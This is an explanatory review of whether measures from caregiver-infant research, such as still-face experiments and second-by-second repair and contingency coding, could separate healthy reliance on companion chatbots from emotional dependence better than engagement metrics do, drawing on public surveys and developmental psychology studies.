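# Can Caregiver-Infant Research Show Whether Companion Chatbot Engagement Metrics Separate Healthy Reliance from Emotional Dependence?

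## Healthy reliance, emotional dependence and the proposed comparison with infants

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a person uses for continuing social or emotional contact, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Companies judge and tune these systems by engagement metrics, which are measures of use such as conversation length, time spent and how often the user returns. Developmental psychologists have spent about fifty years measuring what makes a close relationship between a caregiver and an infant go well. Some of their measures might help to test whether an engagement metric can be used to distinguish people who are doing well with a chatbot from those who are not.

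Suppose a nurse and a student each send a companion chatbot forty messages every evening, between nine and ten o'clock. The nurse goes over the worst moments of her shift, feels calmer and goes to bed. If the service went down for a week, she would be annoyed but would ring her sister instead. The student means to stop after ten messages but never manages to. He has let two friendships lapse because the chatbot is easier company, and he no longer answers a difficult email without asking it what to write. The company's records show the same number of messages, minutes and return visits for both. They also count equally towards retention, the share of users still using a service a given number of days after first using it.

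Engagement metrics don't capture much of what separates healthy reliance from emotional dependence. Some of the difference would appear only if something changed, for instance if the chatbot became unavailable, so logs of uninterrupted use can't show it.

The nurse's case is an example of healthy reliance, which means turning to someone or something for comfort while staying able to stop, cope alone and turn to other people. The student's case is an example of emotional dependence, which is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses other terms for the same contrast. It defines "emotional reliance" as how much a person looks to an AI for comfort and help managing feelings, and calls the troubling form "emotional overreliance".

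### How many people use chatbots for company or comfort

Surveys of the public count users but seldom separate the nurse's kind of use from the student's. Even the counts vary a good deal, mostly because the surveys use different questions and sample different groups.

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily, including 4% who did so almost constantly. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% for finding information. Use for emotional support was more common among younger adults, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026)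 indicates.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger figure, classing 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". Its May 2026 survey counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement or entertainment. Two thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, but only 20% had used it when lonely and 32% to discuss their feelings. Those last two groups make up a little over 5% and just under 9% of adult internet users, so the Elon and Pew surveys roughly agree on these narrower uses.

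The figure also depends on whether it is a share of all adults or only of chatbot users. If a tenth of all American adults seek emotional support from chatbots, and half of adults use chatbots, then about a fifth of chatbot users seek such support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of users did so. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study with a wider category that included coping advice and other help with mental health. In that study, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it in this way, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

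The gap between surveys is even wider for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study in which Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and in most countries they tended to rate that companionship as middling. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to the chatbot, the chatbot affected their social lives, or something else explained both. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% reported a narrower use, mental health support. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) adds that nearly all of these students were also getting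 help from friends, family or professional services, so in that respect they resemble the nurse more than the student. About two thirds of them still wanted more support than they had.

Many users never set out to find a companion. Shi and colleagues compare the process to how friendships form at work. Someone asks a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, gets a warm reply, and next time brings something more personal. Shi and colleagues cite reports from the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude that about 3% of all interactions involve emotional support. That small share is still a very large number of interactions, which is the reason to define companion chatbots by how people use them rather than by how companies advertise them.

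### Why the amount of use sets no threshold

No cutoff in messages or hours separates healthy reliance from dependence in the cases of the nurse and the student. Because they send the same number of messages an evening, any limit on the count classifies them the same way. A limit of thirty flags both of them, and a limit of fifty flags neither.

Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing emotional support with advice. When people use AI to make decisions, researchers have a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether the user accepted output that was wrong or harmful. Comfort cannot be judged wrong in the same way. A threshold based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much, and the amount alone cannot settle that. They therefore ask whether the reliance has become compulsive or exclusive, or has reduced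 the person's autonomy. Among the signs they list are difficulty disengaging, using the AI as the main means of managing one's emotions, handing important judgments over to it, and increasingly putting it ahead of human relationships. They do not list attachment, intimacy or affection, and they think a person can feel all of these towards a chatbot without any loss of well-being or autonomy.

Their definition keeps "intense" alongside "compulsive" and "exclusive", which seems right to a point. A person who talks to a chatbot for twelve hours a day has little time left for anyone else, whatever the conversations are like. Intensity can therefore be a reason to suspect emotional dependence, but it cannot confirm it, and at ordinary levels of use it may not even be grounds for suspicion.

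The new criteria still require a threshold, because compulsion comes in degrees and someone has to decide how hard it must be to stop before the difficulty counts. But greater difficulty in stopping is always worse for the person, whereas sending more messages may be better, worse or neither, depending on why the person sends them. A company that raises the message count therefore can't tell from the count alone whether it has helped users, harmed them or done neither.

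Some users seem unsure whether their use of AI is healthy or dependent. In the Elon survey, 20% of those the Center classed as companion users said they had asked an AI to help them assess this.

### The dependency paradox

Research on adult couples gives another reason not to treat the amount of reliance as a sign of trouble. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney tested the hypothesis that people become less dependent and more self-sufficient when their partner accepts their dependence at the times it is needed, for instance by responding sensitively to signs of distress. This hypothesis runs against the common worry that someone whose partner always responds to their distress will become unable to manage alone.

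Feeney ran two studies of couples, using several methods so that the result would not depend on the weakness of any one. Partners reported on their own relationships, and observers watched them interact in a laboratory. In a separate laboratory task that one partner did individually, the experimenters varied the other partner's assistance and recorded how the first partner responded. Feeney also followed couples for six months to see whether acceptance of dependence preceded more independent pursuit of goals. The results from these methods supported the hypothesis.

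If that is right, relying on someone and being independent are not opposites, and a person may rely on someone a good deal because it helps them be independent. The nurse's forty messages could be reliance of this kind. But the finding does not automatically apply to chatbots. Feeney studied human partners who accepted dependence when it was needed, which means sometimes judging that it isn't needed. Part of her evidence is also correlational, and people who are already self-sufficient may simply be easier to respond to well.

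Feeney's choice of outcome is perhaps more useful here than her result. To find out whether support had made people dependent, she looked at what they did months later to pursue their own goals. Counting how often they had sought support could not have answered that question. Engagement metrics record in great detail how people seek support, but not what they can do without it.

### Mutual regulation

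The infant research starts from a similar idea and examines it on a much finer scale. Its main theory is the mutual regulation model, which the American psychologist Ed Tronick and his colleagues developed. Tronick also co-wrote a recent account of the model, *A two-person neuroscience perspective on parent-infant dyadic expansion of consciousness* (Procissi, Capelli and colleagues, 2026).

Young infants have a limited ability to steady their own emotions, so the caregiver helps by reading the infant's signals and adjusting to them. The infant adjusts to the caregiver in turn. Mutual regulation is this continual adjustment, by which two partners steady each other's emotional state. For example, a baby of a few months may become overexcited during peek-a-boo and turn its head away. If its mother waits, the baby may settle and look back, and the game goes on. If she leans in and continues,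 the baby may turn further away. Procissi and colleagues compare the two partners to a dancing couple whose movements are coordinated but not perfectly choreographed.

The comparison with chatbots uses four terms from this research. Matching is a moment when caregiver and infant are in the same emotional or behavioural state, as when both are smiling at the game. Mismatch is a moment when their states differ, as when the baby has turned away and the mother is still playing. Repair is the return from mismatch to matching, which either partner or both may bring about. Contingency is how well one partner's behaviour can be predicted from what the other has just done.

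In Tronick's model, caregiver and infant are often mismatched even when their relationship is good. Procissi and colleagues describe mismatches as a natural and frequent part of ordinary interaction, and they treat the pair's capacity to repair them as especially important for development. In this account, each mismatch is a very small stress, and an infant who goes through many that are repaired gains practice in recovering. Over the first two years the infant takes on more of the work of recovering, and the caregiver's help supports a growing ability to self-regulate. On this view, a caregiver who never missed a signal would deprive the infant of practice.

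The model is influential, but Procissi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, write that it has received limited empirical investigation, largely because the interplay of two people is difficult to capture in real time.

### The proposal, and what would count against it

In the standard still-face experiment, a caregiver plays with an infant, goes expressionless and then resumes play. Each episode lasts two minutes for every pair, so researchers cannot use the amount of interaction to tell pairs apart. They must instead compare what happens during those minutes, such as how readily the two repair a mismatch or how the infant copes when the caregiver stops responding. The nurse and the student also spend equal hours with the chatbot, so the amount of use cannot distinguish them either.

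The proposal is to adapt measures from infant research that separate good from poor regulation without equating either with time spent with the caregiver. These measures might have counterparts for chatbot users, which might reveal what engagement metrics miss. Researchers could examine how a user fares during an outage, or what happens after the chatbot misjudges the user's mood, including whether the user or the chatbot corrects the mistake.

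This analogy needs testing because adults differ from infants in several ways. An infant cannot choose its caregiver, leave the room or ring a friend. Near-total dependence on one or two people is normal at four months, so exclusivity, a warning sign in the student, is not one in a baby. Infants are also still learning to regulate themselves, whereas the worry about adults is that they may lose some of that ability. Psychologists analyse infants' faces and gestures partly because infants cannot answer questions. Since adults can, a short questionnaire about stopping, coping alone and seeing friends may distinguish healthy reliance from emotional dependence better than any measure adapted from infant research.

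The comparison with infants is useful only if measures borrowed from caregiver-infant research identify users with compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing reliance more accurately than message counts do, and add information beyond what users can report about themselves.

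## Experiments that interrupt a caregiver's responses

When a baby smiles at its mother during play, it may be replying to her or simply enjoying the sight of her face, and an observer can't tell which as long as she keeps responding. Logs of uninterrupted chatbot use have the same drawback. In the still-face experiment, the mother briefly stops responding but stays where she is.

The standard reference for the still-face experiment is the paper that Tronick, Als, Adamson, Wise and Brazelton published in 1978, although Scientific American's *Ed Tronick and the "Still Face Experiment"* cites a 1975 conference paper by Tronick and three colleagues. The five researchers wanted to know whether infants contribute actively to social exchanges, and how they react when a partner breaks the usual pattern. If a baby expected replies, its behaviour should change when the partner's face stopped moving,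 whereas a baby that only enjoyed the sight of a face should not mind much.

### The procedure, episode by episode

The infant sits in a baby seat, facing the caregiver at close range. In the first episode, the caregiver plays with the infant, generally without using toys or picking the baby up. A signal then starts the still-face episode, in which the caregiver keeps looking at the infant but does not speak, smile, touch or react to anything the infant does. A second signal starts the last episode, the reunion. The two-minute length is a convention, and *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2017) gives the original length as three minutes.

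Harrison and Tronick (2022), in *Intersubjectivity*, describe how infants typically react. They first try to win the caregiver back by smiling, gesturing and making sounds. When this fails, they become distressed, and some drool, choke or spit up. They look away, and may turn their heads or arch their backs. Once the caregiver starts responding again, most infants cheer up and go back to playing, but many hesitate first.

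The 1978 paper explained the reaction as a response to contradictory messages, since the caregiver's position and gaze invite an exchange but the blank face signals that none will follow. In the mutual regulation model, the still face is one long mismatch that the infant cannot repair. When its signals get no response, the infant tries to calm itself, for example by looking away. Scientific American's article points out that no theory has fully explained the reaction, although the reaction is robust.

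Some researchers code the video by scoring each episode as a whole. In *The beginning of infant self-regulation*, a study of Dutch and Chinese families, Li (2021) scored positive affect (smiling), negative affect (fussing and crying) and gaze at the parent from 0 to 3. Others code the video frame by frame, recording how often each behaviour occurs and how long it lasts. Nagy and colleagues used this method and covered the adult's part of the screen so that the coders could not tell which episode they were watching.

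Many teams also take bodily measures, and Procissi and colleagues list heart rate, skin conductance, the stress hormone cortisol and vagal tone. Vagal tone, the vagus nerve's calming influence on the heart, normally weakens under stress so that the body can respond. Cortisol does not always rise after a single still face, so *Four-Month-Old Infants' Long-Term Memory for a Stressful Social Event* used a double version, with a second still face and reunion, which produces a cortisol response more reliably.

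### What the pooled studies found

By 2009 researchers had used the procedure in more than 80 studies. Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg combined the results statistically in a series of meta-analyses. The average pattern differs for the three behaviours.

| Behaviour | From play to still face | From still face to reunion | Reunion compared with play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | Falls | Rises | Still lower |
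| Gaze at the adult | Falls | Rises | No overall difference |
| Negative affect | Rises | No significant fall | Still higher |

The first column of changes shows the still-face effect. The last column shows the carry-over effect, in which some of the upset persists after the caregiver starts responding again. Most features of the sample or procedure made little difference. The still-face effect appeared in boys and girls, in infants with and without developmental risk, and in longer and shorter episodes. Age did affect gaze, however. Li reports from the same meta-analysis that infants up to three months old looked at the adult as much in the reunion as in play, while four- and five-month-olds looked less in the reunion.

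In the meta-analysis, infants whose mothers were usually more sensitive, meaning better at reading and answering their signals, also showed more positive affect during the still face. Results for maternal depression were inconclusive.

The average response to a parent's still face describes few individual infants. Li tested 4-month-olds with their mothers and, on a separate visit, with their fathers. Setting other influences aside, the change of episode accounted for 51% of the variation in positive affect and 20% in gaze, but only 7% in negative affect. Depending on the country and the parent, 58% to 72% of infants smiled less when the parent's face went still, and 7% to 22% fussed or cried more. Around two thirds did not fuss or cry in any of the three episodes. At most 23% of the infants in any group showed the full textbook sequence for any one behaviour.

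Some of this must come from the method. Li's still face lasted one minute, and a coarse four-point scale will miss small changes. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry* used a version adapted for smartphones and found a still-face effect in 68% of infants for positive affect and 53% for negative affect, so the proportion that become distressed depends a good deal on the set-up. But *Robust patterns and individual variations* (Mesman, Linting and colleagues, 2013) had already found large differences between infants within a single sample of 115 mothers and babies, alongside the usual group pattern. Most infants smile less when the caregiver stops responding, and open protest is common but far from universal.

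Most of the evidence comes from Western mothers, but some studies include other cultures. Li found the usual changes in smiling and gaze in both countries, but the Chinese infants' negative affect did not rise when the parent's face went still. *Universality without uniformity* compares 3-month-olds in the German city of Münster with infants in Kichwa families in rural Ecuador, where the researchers had expected a weaker effect. Both groups looked less at the unresponsive adult, and the drop was larger in Ecuador (1.78 standard deviations, against 1.00 in Münster). These estimates are rough because the study included only 44 infants. No study has yet found a culture without the effect, but its strength and the way infants express it clearly vary.

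### Whether infants are trying to bring the caregiver back

A baby that makes more noise during the still face may be calling the caregiver back, or it may just be upset. Bourvis, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges*, tried to separate these possibilities. To vary the stress while keeping the break in communication the same, they recorded 121 mothers with infants of three or six months and assigned each pair at random to one of three kinds of still face. Some mothers kept a blank face but touched the baby affectionately, some gave the standard still face, and some held the baby's arms down.

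The infants' vocalisations grew longer during the still face and stayed long in the reunion. Among 3-month-olds, the average vocalisation lasted 0.54 seconds in play and 1.18 seconds in the reunion, and the pauses between vocalisations shrank from 1.22 to 0.74 seconds. The babies also responded within three seconds to more of their mothers' vocalisations, 46% before the still face and 59% afterwards. Six-month-olds changed in much the same way. The kind of still face did not affect the length of the infants' vocalisations. Bourvis and colleagues conclude that stress alone cannot explain the pattern, and they think the infants were trying to restore the exchange.

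This conclusion is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The coders counted crying as vocalisation, along with babbling and laughter, so a few babies who cried throughout the reunion would lengthen the average, and the scores varied very widely after the still face. The argument about stress also depends on finding no difference between three fairly small groups, and its evidence that touch reduces the stress comes from an earlier experiment.

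Sounds other than distress are better evidence that infants bid for a response. *Mother–Infant Skin-to-Skin Contact* describes a comparison between babies who had extra skin-to-skin contact with their mothers after birth and babies who did not. At three months, when the mother's face went still, the babies without extra contact made fewer non-distressed sounds, which is the usual effect, while the babies with extra contact made more. The babies with extra contact may have learned to expect that calling works. If so, the more persistent bids came from the pairs who had more contact after birth.

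Even newborns may start adjusting to such interruptions. Nagy and colleagues put 84 newborns, the youngest two hours old, through the procedure twice, usually about a day apart, with an experimenter in place of the mother. Both times the newborns looked away and cried more when the experimenter went still, and the crying continued into the reunion. In the first session, their looks at the experimenter fell from 6.7 a minute in play to 5.4 during the still face and 4.9 in the reunion. In the second, they fell from 6.5 to 5.1 during the still face but recovered almost completely, to 6.3, in the reunion.

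Nagy and colleagues speculate that the babies had learned that the partner would come back. They argue against habituation because the second still face disturbed the newborns as much as the first. But the babies were at least a day older by the second still face, a large difference at that age, and the study had no comparison group of the same age seeing the still face for the first time. Other researchers have doubted that newborns show the effect at all. Bertin and Striano did not find it in 18 newborns, and Bigelow and Power found that one-week-old infants looked away but did not change their smiling or vocalising. Nagy and colleagues reply that both teams used a still face of only one minute, which is too short for newborns, and measured behaviours that newborns seldom show.

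### Presence without contingency

In the still-face procedure, the caregiver stops responding to the infant, and the face and voice also lose their liveliness. An infant might be reacting only to the loss of liveliness. In *Sensitivity to the context of facial expression in the still face*, Striano and Liszkowski (2005) partly separated the two changes by having a stranger freeze for 30 seconds with either a neutral or a happy face. Infants of three and six months looked and smiled less during these episodes, so a pleasant expression was not enough to keep them engaged. But a frozen smile is also odd to look at, and the infants may have been reacting to that rather than to the lack of response.

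Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published a stricter test in 1985. Mother and baby sat in separate rooms and saw each other live over closed-circuit television. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* notes that this arrangement leaves their responsiveness to each other intact. The experimenters then showed the baby a recording of its mother from a few moments earlier. She smiled, moved and talked exactly as she had before. The only change was that her behaviour no longer depended on what the baby was doing at that moment. Nagy and colleagues, summarising this and related experiments with infants of 6 to 12 weeks, report that the replay confused and upset the infants, and that they happily re-engaged when the live picture returned.

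If infants react differently to the replay, the cause cannot be the mother's presence, her expression or the amount of stimulation, because these are the same as in the live interaction. This effect has been harder to replicate than the still-face effect. Murray and Trevarthen tested only a handful of infants, and a baby who sees the live mother first and the replay second may fuss during the replay because it is tired. In 1999, Nadel and colleagues addressed this order problem by switching from live to replay and back to live without a break, and 2-month-olds responded to the replay and recovered afterwards. However, Rochat, Neisser and Marian had reported in 1998 that they could not find the effect at that age.

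The mixed results are not very surprising, because a lively recording will sometimes match what the baby is doing by chance, and the mismatch may take a while to become obvious, whereas a blank face is wrong from the first second. Some infants seem to detect a loss of contingency by two or three months, but this loss alone seems to have a weaker and less reliable effect than the full still-face procedure.

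The same distinction applies to interrupting a chatbot. During an outage the partner is gone, as when the mother leaves the room. A chatbot that stayed on the screen but sent only blank messages would be closer to the still face, and one that sent warm replies to last week's messages would be closer to the replay. A user could find all three upsetting, but for different reasons.

### Why protest does not indicate an unhealthy bond

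Many babies in good relationships fuss when their mothers stop responding, so fussing is not by itself evidence that the bond is unhealthy. It is also not much evidence that a bond exists, since infants react the same way to a stranger, and newborns did so with an experimenter they had just met.

A weak reaction is not reassuring either. In *The impact of maternal anxiety disorder on mother-infant interaction*, infants in the comparison group showed the usual drop in positive engagement from play to still face, but infants whose mothers had an anxiety disorder did not. Their engagement had less room to fall because it was already lower during play, not because they were coping better. *The Face-to-Face Still-Face (FFSF) Paradigm in Clinical Settings* (Giusti, Provenzi and Montirosso, 2018) cites a similar absence of the usual drop in infants with Down syndrome, which probably has more to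 do with the infant than with the mother. Counting protests would not have shown an observer the reason in either case.

The caregiver's ordinary behaviour is also more closely related to the infant's positive affect than to its negative affect. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* describes a study by Erickson and Lowe in which more responsive mothers had infants with more positive affect, both before the still face (a correlation of .70) and after it (.64). Responsiveness did not correlate significantly with negative affect.

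In the 2009 meta-analysis, however, infants who showed more positive and less negative affect during the still face were more likely to be securely attached at one year, meaning roughly that they sought comfort from the parent when upset and settled once they got it. An infant who protests a great deal is therefore somewhat less likely than average to turn out secure. But the link is modest, and a behavior that differs only a little between two groups can be nearly useless for telling which group an individual infant belongs to.

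For example, suppose that 10 in every 100 chatbot users are emotionally dependent, and that an outage upsets 9 of them. It also upsets 54 of the other 90, because people tend to dislike losing something that comforts them. Of the 63 upset users, only 9, or one in seven, are dependent. Someone who took distress as proof of dependence would misclassify the other 54, including the nurse who was annoyed by the outage.

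Separation distress is therefore a poor test of dependence in both settings. A researcher who interrupts a relationship has to record what else the person does, such as whether they find another way to calm down or turn to somebody else.

### What recovery at reunion adds

During the reunion, the infant can turn to the caregiver again. Giusti and colleagues use this episode to assess how well the infant can draw on the parent to recover from stress and whether it remembers the interruption. Tronick puts more weight on the reunion than on the upset that precedes it. In a teaching video from Macmillan, he distinguishes "the good, the bad, and the ugly". The good is ordinary play, the bad is an upset that the infant can overcome, as it does when play resumes, and the ugly is an upset with no chance of getting back to the good.

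However, incomplete recovery is also normal. On average, negative affect does not fall significantly in the reunion, so a baby still fussing after two minutes is behaving much like the average baby in the meta-analysis. Harrison and Tronick interpret the infant's hesitation at the start of the reunion as an attempt to make sense of what happened, almost as if it were asking whether it can trust the mother's return. That interpretation infers a lot from a few seconds of behaviour, and leftover arousal would produce much the same hesitation.

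The differences between pairs are more useful than the average. Nagy and colleagues describe a double still-face experiment in which Haley and Stansbury found that infants of more responsive mothers recovered better in the reunion, although some planned comparisons were not significant. Procissi and colleagues report that infants of less responsive mothers tend to show stronger signs of bodily stress during the reunion. They also cite evidence that infants in pairs that repair more mismatches in ordinary play respond differently to the still face and the reunion.

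Recovery also seems to depend on the pair and not just on the baby. The infants in Li's study went through the still-face procedure with each parent. From still face to reunion, their negative affect tended to fall with the mother and rise with the father. Li attributes other differences between the parents to mothers generally having more experience with young infants and a wider repertoire of routines, which might also explain this difference. Testing the babies with only one parent would have given a misleading picture of how well they recover.

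Bodily measures do not show clearly what good recovery looks like. Moore and colleagues (2009) found that infants of more sensitive mothers had a continued decrease in vagal tone during the reunion, which could mean that they were still engaged. Conradt and Ablow (2010) found that higher sensitivity went with an increase, which looks more like calming down. Because either result can be explained after the fact, vagal tone cannot serve as a score for healthy recovery until researchers can predict which one to expect.

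Infants' responses to the procedure predict some later outcomes. Apart from the link with attachment, Li cites a study in which infants who failed to smile during the still face at 6 months showed more aggressive and disruptive behaviour at 18 months. Yato, Tanaka and colleagues (2010), in *Infant Responses to Maternal Still Face at 9 Months Predict Social Abilities*, followed 231 Japanese children and found that their responses at 9 months predicted their social abilities at 18 months, as observed while the mother taught the child a task. These associations are useful for comparing groups but too weak to predict how a particular child will turn out. They are based on a few minutes in an unfamiliar seat, and the baby may have slept badly. The findings on attachment and smiling also concern behaviour during the still face rather than the reunion. The evidence that recovery in the reunion separately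 predicts later development is more limited than its importance in the theory would suggest.

Reunion behavior is also harder to interpret in chatbot users. For an infant, calming down quickly when the caregiver returns is a good sign, because infants of that age are supposed to rely on a caregiver. In an adult who is miserable throughout an outage, feeling better within a minute of its ending can instead be a sign of dependence, like a smoker's relief at finding a cigarette. The student might well do better on this measure than the nurse, who had already calmed down by other means and had little left to recover from. For adults, the interruption itself is probably more informative, because it shows whether the person could settle before the chatbot came back.

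## Second-by-second records of caregivers and infants at play

Ordinary play contains many short, unplanned mismatches, unlike the single long one that the researcher creates in the still face. Most end too quickly for an observer in the room to write down, so researchers film the caregiver and infant face to face and work through the recording second by second. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* (Provenzi, Scotto di Minico and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 82 studies of such exchanges between mothers and infants. About 70% took place in a laboratory, and the average sample was 56 pairs, so much of the evidence in this field comes from a few minutes of play by a few dozen families per study.

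### How coders turn film into states

Müller, Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, describe a typical procedure. For every second of film, a trained coder assigns one state to the infant and one to the mother, based on face, gaze and voice. The infant may be protesting, withdrawn, busy with an object, watching the mother, or positively engaged with her. The mother may be hostile, intrusive or withdrawn, attending to something else, watching the baby quietly, watching while talking warmly, or fully and positively engaged. The coders did not know which mothers had a psychiatric diagnosis. Two of them independently scored the same nine films with good agreement (a kappa of 0.82 for infants and 0.73 for mothers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

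This gives two parallel sequences of states, and the researcher has to decide which combinations count as a match. Müller and colleagues counted a positive match when the mother was positive or talking warmly and the baby was either positive or just watching her. *Effectiveness of an Attachment-Based Intervention Program in Promoting Emotion Regulation and Attachment*, a pilot study with adolescent mothers, used a stricter rule. Its coders classified both partners' expressions as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a match only if both were positive or both were neutral. They left out moments when both were negative, because a mother and baby who are upset together share a state but are not coordinating well.

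Coding the partners separately also has a drawback. Fantasia, Galbusera and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking Intrusiveness* that researchers who score mother and baby separately and combine the scores afterwards lose track of whether an act started an exchange or responded to the partner. In many baby games the mother pokes, pulls and shakes the infant, who enjoys it and may get upset if she leaves that part out. A coder with a category for intrusive touch could easily score these gestures as intrusive. The scheme that Müller and colleagues used is meant to avoid this by defining intrusive acts as ones the mother carries out regardless of what the baby is doing, but the coder still has to decide when she is too loud or too close.

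### Repair, contingency and synchrony as numbers

The simplest measure is the share of seconds a pair spends in a match. The repair rate is the number of returns from mismatch to match per minute. Time to repair is how long a mismatch lasts before the pair returns to a match. Some researchers average this over all the mismatches in an episode. Müller and colleagues instead counted the seconds from the start of the episode to the first positive match, so their measure covers only the first repair.

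Contingency depends on the order of events. A researcher can, for example, compare how often a mother smiles just after her baby smiles with how often she smiles when the baby has not. The comparison is needed because a mother who smiles nearly all the time will score high on the first measure whatever the baby does.

Beebe, Messinger and colleagues, in *A Systems View of Mother–Infant Face-to-Face Communication* (2016), use a method that takes in the whole range of expression. Coders place each partner's face on a scale from negative to positive every second, and a statistical model predicts each score from what both partners were doing just before. In a simplified form, the model for the mother is:

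M(t) = a + b × M(t − 1) + c × I(t − 1) + error

M(t) is the mother's score at second t, and I(t − 1) is the infant's score one second earlier. The coefficient b is self-contingency, or how well the mother's last expression predicts her next one. The coefficient c is interactive contingency, or how much her score follows the infant's previous score after the model accounts for her own previous score. A second equation with the roles reversed gives the infant's adjustment to the mother. Both coefficients describe how predictable a partner's behaviour was, and neither shows that one partner caused the other's behaviour.

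In their large community sample of 4-month-olds, Beebe and colleagues found that self-contingency was much stronger than interactive contingency, as people's facial expressions mostly persist from one moment to the next. Mothers also adjusted to infants more than infants adjusted to mothers, as one would expect since adults have much more control over the exchange.

Either contingency or matching can be found without the other. Suppose a mother brightens whenever her baby brightens and sobers whenever it sobers, but always stays two steps more cheerful. Her expression is perfectly predictable from the baby's, yet they are never in the same state. If the two stare blankly at each other for two minutes, they match throughout, but a contingency analysis has no changes to analyze.

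Synchrony is the least settled of these terms. It usually means that two partners' behaviour rises and falls together over time, allowing for a short delay, or lag. But of the 17 synchrony papers whose methods Provenzi and colleagues examined, only four fixed the lag in advance, at one to three seconds. Six let it vary freely, and three set it to zero, which removes the delay that is supposed to distinguish synchrony from matching. Two papers that report "high synchrony" may therefore have measured different things.

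### How much of the time pairs match

Tronick and Jeffrey Cohn published the classic measurements in 1989. They filmed 54 mother-infant pairs, 18 each at three, six and nine months, and measured matching and synchrony. Coordination increased with the infant's age, and mothers spent more time coordinated with sons than with daughters. But at every age, pairs were coordinated for only a small proportion of the time, so Tronick and Cohn suggested describing interactions by how pairs move between coordinated and uncoordinated states, as well as by how coordinated they are overall.

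Popular accounts say that caregivers and infants match about 30% of the time, and credit the number to Tronick's *Emotions and Emotional Communication in Infants* (1989). The figure is rough, because it depends heavily on the matching rule. *Mutual positive engagement with mother* (Abney, Sheinkopf and colleagues, 2026) analysed 974 mothers and 4-month-olds, by far the largest sample here. During play, the most common combination was a positive mother with a neutral infant, which the study classes as a mismatch. Many of the same seconds would count as a match under the looser rule that Müller and colleagues used, since the baby only has to be watching.

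In the larger study, the mother was also the positive one in most mismatches during play. Abney and colleagues analysed 5,512 stretches in which only the mother was positive and 185 in which only the infant was. The typical mismatch at this age is a mother trying to amuse a baby who is not amused at that moment. In 95% of the positive matches in play, the mother became positive first and the baby completed the match by becoming positive too.

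### Two pairs with equal time and unequal repair

Suppose two mothers each play with their baby for 120 seconds. Both pairs start mismatched, end matched, and spend 36 seconds, or 30% of the time, matched. The first pair makes 20 repairs and the second makes 12.

| Measure | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length of play | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Total time matched | 36 seconds | 36 seconds |
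| Repairs | 20 | 12 |
| Average mismatch | 4.2 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average match | 1.8 seconds | 3 seconds |

The average length of a mismatch distinguishes these pairs, while the length of play and the total matched time do not. This average is the total mismatched time divided by the number of repairs, which gives 84 ÷ 20 = 4.2 seconds for the first pair and 84 ÷ 12 = 7 seconds for the second. The baby in the second pair therefore waits two thirds longer, on average, for a repair.

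The first pair does worse on the last row of the table. Because the totals are equal, a pair that repairs more often must also fall out of step more often, and its matches are shorter. A high repair rate is therefore not good in itself. A third pair that fell out of step only twice in two minutes, for three seconds each time, would have the lowest repair rate of the three but would also repair the fastest. Time to repair is the safer measure of how well a pair recovers, and it is best read alongside the number of mismatches.

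Real data show a similar divergence. Weinberg, Tronick and colleagues (1999) filmed 81 six-month-olds with their mothers for *Gender differences in emotional expressivity and self-regulation during early infancy*. Mother-son pairs had higher synchrony scores than mother-daughter pairs but took longer to repair their mismatches. A researcher would therefore have ranked the mother-son pairs higher on synchrony but lower on speed of repair.

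### What faster repair goes with

The figures of 20 and 12 repairs correspond to rates from a study of infants' heart regulation. Provenzi and colleagues report that among 65 healthy 4-month-olds, pairs made about one repair every 6 seconds if the infant regulated well, and about one every 10 seconds if it did not. Regulating well meant that the infant's vagal tone dropped under the stress of the still face, as it normally should. The result does not show whether frequent repair trains the infant's nervous system or whether an infant with a flexible nervous system is easier to get back in step with.

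Corinna Reck and colleagues compared 28 mothers who had postpartum depression with 34 healthy mothers, a sample that Fantasia and colleagues later drew on. Procissi and colleagues report that pairs with a depressed mother repaired fewer mismatches and took longer to do so. This fits the theory, but it may partly result from how matches are defined. If a match requires the mother to look or sound positive, a mother who smiles less will produce fewer matches and take longer to reach them, even if she notices her baby's signals as quickly as other mothers do. Her baby may still be worse off for seeing fewer smiles, but that would be a different problem from a failure to repair.

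The evidence on stress hormones comes from an earlier study by Müller's group, which measured cortisol in the saliva of infants from 46 pairs, some with anxious mothers. Procissi and colleagues report that successful repair went with a weaker stress response.

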